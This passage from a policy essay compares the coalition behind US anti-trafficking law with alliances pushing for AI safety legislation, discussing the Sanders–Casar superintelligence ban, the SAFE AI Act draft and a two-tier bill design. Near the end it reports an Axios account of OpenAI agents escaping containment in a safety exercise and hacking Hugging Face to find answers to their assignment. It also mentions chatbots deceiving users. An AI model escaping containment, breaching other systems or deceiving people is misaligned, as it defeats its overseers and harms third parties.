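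The elections also left fewer Republicans in Congress who owed something to the safety movement. Public First had deliberately supported candidates of both parties. Gage found that its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, with Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska the main exception. Four of the losing Republicans were running for the House in Texas, Alabama and Florida. This pattern may be largely the result of a Democratic wave, which would have beaten many of the Republicans whatever their views on AI.

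Left and right voted together against the data centers that AI companies need. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures in ten states, and voters went against the industry in 40, including almost 20 in Ohio. Residents could oppose a data center because of electricity bills, land, noise or dislike of billionaires, without first agreeing on a national policy.

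## Building AI safety alliances: what the trafficking campaign suggests

The trafficking campaign is a single case, and people study it because it succeeded. Organizers of AI safety alliances can learn from it what to watch for, but not which methods caused the success. Hardly anyone seems to have compared the two in print. Spitfire News came closest when it cited FOSTA, which Congress passed eighteen years after the TVPA, as a warning to Humans First. Every lesson for AI is therefore an inference. The lessons about winning votes carry over badly, but those about trust between partners and the years after a law passes carry over better.

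### A clause that both sides want

Evangelicals and abolitionist feminists condemned the sex trade for different reasons, but both wanted long prison terms for pimps and traffickers. Many critics of AI share only a dislike of the companies, which can be enough to stop a data center from being built but not to write a law. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that Sanders and Steve Bannon have both taken up the fight against data centers.

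Peyton Hornberger of the Alliance for Secure AI told Woolf that the skeptics' worries fall into "two big buckets", immediate harms and existential threats. A parent worried about chatbots does not necessarily have a reason to support a bill on existential threats. Whittier also cites research in which even a shared threat did not produce coalitions between groups with very different ideologies.

A rule against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, may be the best candidate for a shared clause. Safety groups fear that people would lose control of the process. Some religious conservatives object because they think God gave humans a special place, and progressives distrust the few companies that would own the result. The Pro-Human AI Declaration already contains such a rule. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has proposed a "skinny bill" on the subject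 for the next Congress and thinks it might attract Republicans, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026).

A bill's sponsors matter as much as its subject. Chris Smith had a Democratic partner on each of his trafficking bills, but Casar and Sanders introduced their larger bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, without a Republican. Sanders's office announced it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* as a way to stop "AI oligarchs". The bill quickly acquired a party label, as in the headline of Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Bannon had signed a call for such a ban eleven months earlier, but a conservative who wanted to support this one would have to join a progressive project that would also create a new cabinet department.

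Horowitz was wrong that covering forced labor would sink the trafficking bill. A narrow AI bill may also have to cover more, perhaps including protections for children or workers.

### Separate letters without secrecy

In January 2000, conservatives and feminists sent the Clinton White House separate letters making the same objection. AI campaigners usually sign one joint letter. On September 16, 2026, for example, 20 organizations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter posted by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a bipartisan policy group. They asked for safety standards that the government sets and enforces, mandatory independent testing of advanced models, and a federal minimum that lets states go further.

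The signers ranged from the conservative Institute for Family Studies to Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. But most were consumer, technology policy and AI safety organizations, so a Republican senator could reasonably doubt that many of his voters agreed. He would probably pay more attention to the same three requests in a separate letter from Southern Baptists or Republican state legislators. In 2025, the Republican governors and Texas state senator Angela Paxton wrote their own letters against the moratorium on state AI laws, and those were hard to dismiss as left-wing.

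Separate letters also spare the partners from sharing an office, which did not work for Humans First.

An alliance like the one in 2000 would be much harder to keep quiet today. Many progressives did not know about the trafficking alliance even after the law passed, whereas an essay on Humans First's links to effective altruism was circulating among millions of people during the group's meeting. An organizer can still carry messages between people who refuse to meet, but should assume that a hostile writer will eventually describe the arrangement, including who pays for it.

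### Saying what the partners disagree about

Among the trafficking allies, the open agreement to set abortion aside caused less resentment than the abolitionists' silence about prostitution.

An AI safety alliance may split over whether and when a ban on superintelligence should end. Some supporters would lift the ban once scientists knew how to build the technology safely. Others think nothing should ever take humanity's place and would keep the ban even then. Both groups could sign the October 2025 statement. If scientists ever announced that they had solved the safety problem, the first group might find its partners fighting to keep the ban.

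Hiding an aim can make recruiting easier, as it did in 1999 and 2000, and an organizer who needed to win only one vote in Congress might choose to do it. But Congress will have to amend any AI law as the technology changes, so the partners will need to trust each other well after the first vote. Many activists have also already published their views on AI, where opponents can find them.

The signers of the September letter took a small step toward openness by calling their three demands a minimum and saying that whistleblower protections and further rules on children's chatbots also deserved attention. But most of them probably agree on those matters. A more open document would list their real disputes, such as whether the ban should ever end, whether to take money from AI companies, and how much state law to give up in exchange for a federal law.

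### Defining the target: the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on September 3, 2026, and released it on September 23. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, counts an AI system as superintelligence if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts any system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The bill would ban developing or deploying either kind, and would pause work on advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place.

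The bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. It defines a "precursor" trait as one that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six, according to Reason, a libertarian magazine. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and companies could not use one internally. The traits include the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and to circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions.

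Reason objects that this would outlaw AI that companies already use. It relies on the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers. It also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the speedup came from using AI in research. People could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the sponsors' statement leaves much less room to dispute that today's models "automate" it.

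Reason opposes most regulation, but its reading is hard to fault on this point. The sponsors could reply that a pause is meant to stop today's most advanced systems, but that doesn't fit well with Casar's assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Chatbots already deceive people at times, so the trait of deceiving humans could cover very ordinary products. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Congress similarly extended the crime of sex trafficking to reckless conduct in 2008, but that crime still required force, fraud, coercion or a child victim.

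The bill's wording has already put off possible allies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposed the bill on the day it was announced, arguing that a permanent ban by one country went too far. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that the sponsors "deserve credit" but that Congress needed "a more measured approach".

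The 2007 House bill on sex trafficking had run into similar trouble, when groups that all opposed trafficking objected to the broad new crime it would have created.

### A two-tier version

The TVPA defines sex trafficking broadly but attaches most of its consequences to severe forms. An AI law could likewise define a harm broadly and reserve most consequences for its severe forms.

The broad tier would cover any system with at least one of the six traits. Its developer would have to report it and let the government test it. Congress could use the same category when it funded research or told diplomats what to negotiate. The narrow tier would carry the ban and the prison terms. It would cover a system with one of the traits only if a prosecutor could also prove certain conduct by the developer, such as letting the system train its successor with nobody approving the steps, releasing it after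 it failed a government test, or keeping it running after an order to stop. This conduct requirement would serve the same purpose as the requirement of force, fraud or coercion in the TVPA.

Congress waived that proof in 2000 when the victim was a child. The AI equivalent would be an ability so dangerous that the government would not have to prove anything more, such as the ability to give an amateur real help with a biological weapon. The table compares this hypothetical design with the bill as Reason and Roll Call describe it.

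| Case | Sanders–Casar bill | Two-tier version |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers use a model to write code and run experiments, but approve each step | Illegal if this "greatly" accelerates AI research | Developer must report it and allow tests |
| A system designs and trains its successor with nobody approving the steps | Illegal | Illegal |
| A model gives an amateur real help with a biological weapon | Illegal | Illegal without further proof |
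| A chatbot sometimes deceives its users | Probably illegal | Developer must report it and allow tests |
| A hobbyist keeps a copy of a model that can hack into computers | Illegal, because possession counts | No duty for the hobbyist; developer must report it |

Marcus and Steinhauser might find this version easier to support. Conservatives could cite the broad tier as proof that Congress sees such machines as a threat to humanity's place, and companies could point out that most of their current products remained legal.

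The design would postpone the question of whether it is wrong to build a machine that outthinks people even if its owners can control it. The partners would then fight over that question in the new agency, in the choice of tests and in later bills. The abolitionists' failure in 2007 suggests that supporters of a total ban should not count on winning those fights.

Delay would also be much more dangerous. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years cannot wait until the mid-2030s for Congress to finish legislating. Drafters could reduce this danger by making the move between tiers automatic. For example, the ban would apply without another vote once tests showed that a system could do most AI research unaided. But the companies would then focus on influencing the tests.

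Members of Congress have written milder versions of the same idea. Rep. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte drafted the Great American AI Act in June. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office lists separate definitions for a "frontier developer" and a "large frontier developer". These definitions classify companies rather than systems, and a small company can build a dangerous model. A bill by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, is closer to a standalone broad tier. Under the text on congress.wiki, the government would test advanced systems and use the results to help Congress judge whether AI could reach superintelligence or escape human oversight. Congress would decide later how to respond.

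### Who would control enforcement

The SAFE AI Act leaves much more of the definition to officials. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Don Beyer of Virginia and Sara Jacobs of California, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy of Utah. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) on November 19, and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later.

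Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rank the draft above the two other serious bills on advanced AI, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a company's models gain abilities or what goes into developing them, and could require a set level of human oversight. Hashim thinks these powers would let the center ban fully automated AI research. The draft therefore covers a practice on Sanders and Casar's list of traits, but officials would decide where to draw the line and could move it as the technology changed.

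| | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Enforcer** | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | Commerce Department |
| **Testing** | Companies submit plans before development and need approval before public release | Government evaluators inside companies test models before any use |
| **While officials write the rules** | Advanced development stops | Development continues, but the secretary can issue emergency orders to halt |
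| **Sponsors** | One independent, one Democrat | Two Democrats, one Republican |

The president chooses the head of either department. The trafficking allies experienced the effects of this when George W. Bush's officials took over the TVPA's grants. If Congress passed the SAFE draft in the spring of 2027, Donald Trump's commerce secretary would write the standards, and most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months later, around the presidential election of November 2028. A new administration could begin rewriting the standards a few months after that. Progressives and conservatives in the alliance should both ask whether they would trust the other side's appointee with the power to limit how fast any company's AI improves.

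The two bills also give officials opposite reasons to delay, because unfinished rules would keep the pause in force under the Sanders–Casar bill but leave companies mostly free under the SAFE draft. Companies would therefore want the department to work quickly under the first bill, and might settle for almost any rules to end the pause, while under the second they would want it to work slowly.

Trump's government already reviews advanced models. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the government's current approval system law, and that a White House group called the SI Force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. This makes a hostile commerce secretary somewhat less likely than Trump's speeches suggest, though a president can abandon a system he set up.

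An alliance can protect itself by giving power to people outside the administration. Trafficking victims, for example, can sue without waiting for a prosecutor. The SAFE draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which should let courts act even when the department does not. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so state officials would keep their powers too.

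The choice of testers needs similar attention. FRONTIER and MONITOR would rely on independent verification organizations instead of government staff. In the trafficking program, one contract with the Catholic bishops reopened the dispute over abortion. A disagreement about who may certify AI models could similarly divide an AI alliance, because its partners disagree about whether anyone with ties to the companies or to effective altruism is independent.

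### What should expire

Renewals gave the trafficking allies a reason to keep meeting, but they also let Smith hold up the programs over abortion. Opponents gain leverage over whichever side needs the renewal.

AI campaigners can apply this to preemption. Roll Call reported that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would override state laws for only three years. AI companies would then have to ask Congress to extend the override, and safety groups could demand something in return. LawAI reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption before he persuaded Trahan. She wrote that news of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the bill. Her revised FRONTIER Act would leave stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it, but the two are still talking.

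A safety alliance should want its gains to last and its concessions to expire. Its opponents will want the reverse, so the alliance won't get all of this. It could at least make the regulator's powers permanent and keep each technical standard in force until officials replace it. Fixed review dates would still be useful, because AI standards go out of date quickly.

### Who pays without a seat

The trafficking coalition did not include sex workers, and its members later backed the anti-prostitution pledge and FOSTA over the objections of groups that worked with sex workers.

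Several groups could be in a similar position over AI. The Sanders–Casar ban on possession could apply to hobbyists, university researchers and small firms that run models on their own computers. A law meant for children might require adults who want privacy to show identity documents. Patients might wait longer for new treatments. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, responded to the announcement of the ban by warning of lost medical breakthroughs and higher costs for families. ITIF reliably defends technology, but that doesn't make its point about patients wrong. Casar seems to accept part of it, since he told reporters he was excited about medical uses.

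Keeping the AI companies out of the New Orleans meeting was a sensible way to avoid capture, but that concern applies less to hobbyists and hospitals, which don't lobby the way those companies do. An alliance can exclude the industry from its strategy sessions and still show the draft to the people it would affect.

### Where the comparison fails

The TVPA faced no opponent comparable to the AI companies, because traffickers do not lobby Congress. Woolf reports that in August 2025, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI were among those who pledged $200 million to two political groups that would oppose AI skeptics.

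An organized opponent can also exploit disagreements within an alliance. The trafficking coalition stayed quiet about prostitution until the vote in 2000 partly because nobody had a reason to pay someone to raise the issue. AI companies and their allies have a strong incentive to publicize a rift between evangelicals and progressives.

The industry can also offer to write the law. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make it harder than it is now to prevent the release of a dangerous model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" and that the company promised changes. AI safety groups,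 some of which share donors, staff or goals with Anthropic, constantly have to decide whether to accept help from the companies they want to regulate, a decision the trafficking allies never faced.

The trafficking campaign also had survivors who could describe the harm in person. Child-safety campaigners have similar witnesses, including Matthew Raine, who told senators that a chatbot had encouraged his 16-year-old son's suicide. Campaigners concerned about extinction can't have such witnesses, because it would leave no survivors. The closest substitute is an accident. Axios describes one in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. Such events can move legislators, as the news about Mythos moved Trahan, but organizers cannot control when they happen.

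The TVPA required no sacrifice that most voters would notice, but a pause on advanced AI could affect jobs, pensions and products that many people use every day. It could also affect the contest with China, which had no counterpart in the trafficking debate because no country feared that restricting trafficking would put it behind a rival. Trump said during UN General Assembly week in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Congress could grade other governments on trafficking without giving up much, and still gain if they ignored the grades. A ban on superintelligence would fail if another country built it, which is why Marcus objects to acting alone and why Sanders and Casar would direct the State Department to seek international agreements.

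Finally, Congress was able to fix several defects in the trafficking law in later renewals. If the people who fear extinction from AI are right, a serious mistake in an AI law might leave nobody to fix it. They therefore have less reason than the abolitionists had to accept a partial law now and hope to get the rest later.

### Whether a broad alliance blurs the warning about extinction

Some of the industry's critics think talk of extinction is a sales trick, and an alliance that includes them may avoid the subject. Legislators may then pass the easiest clauses, usually those on children, and consider AI dealt with. Hashim had a related fear that Anthropic's draft could forestall stronger regulation. Protection from extinction could be neglected in an AI law, as forced labor was in the enforcement of the TVPA.

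The September letter to the Senate is good evidence for the opposite view. Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology, and the Institute for Family Studies both signed a statement that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". All three of its demands concerned advanced AI, and it listed children's chatbots only among issues to address later. An alliance with a wide membership can therefore make a narrow set of demands. Congress would also probably have taken years longer to pass a law on forced labor without the campaign against the sex trade.

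An alliance is in danger when its demands become as broad as its membership. The Pro-Human AI Declaration has 33 principles, and a legislator could adopt the ten easiest and truthfully say that she had supported it. Safety groups can best protect themselves by deciding in advance which clause they will not trade away, and telling their partners.

### Warning signs

An organizer who noticed any of these would have reason to stop and ask questions:

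- The partners can all name the company they dislike, but not the clause they want.
- All the sponsors come from one party, and newspapers have started to describe the bill by that party's name.
- Only one person can telephone the other wing.
- A partner would be embarrassed if a newspaper printed its list of donors.
- Members avoid a subject in meetings that they write about elsewhere.
- The sponsors have said in public that products already on sale have the traits their bill would ban.
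- The heaviest penalties depend on what a system could do, and no test or conduct would settle the matter.
- Groups that want the same result have praised the sponsors and declined to endorse the bill.
- Nobody has asked which president will appoint the enforcer on the day the law takes effect.
- The alliance needs the next renewal more than its opponents do.
- People who would lose access to something learned about the bill from the news.
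- The sponsors would still call it a victory if Congress dropped everything about advanced AI.
- The moderates stopped coming to meetings after the vote.
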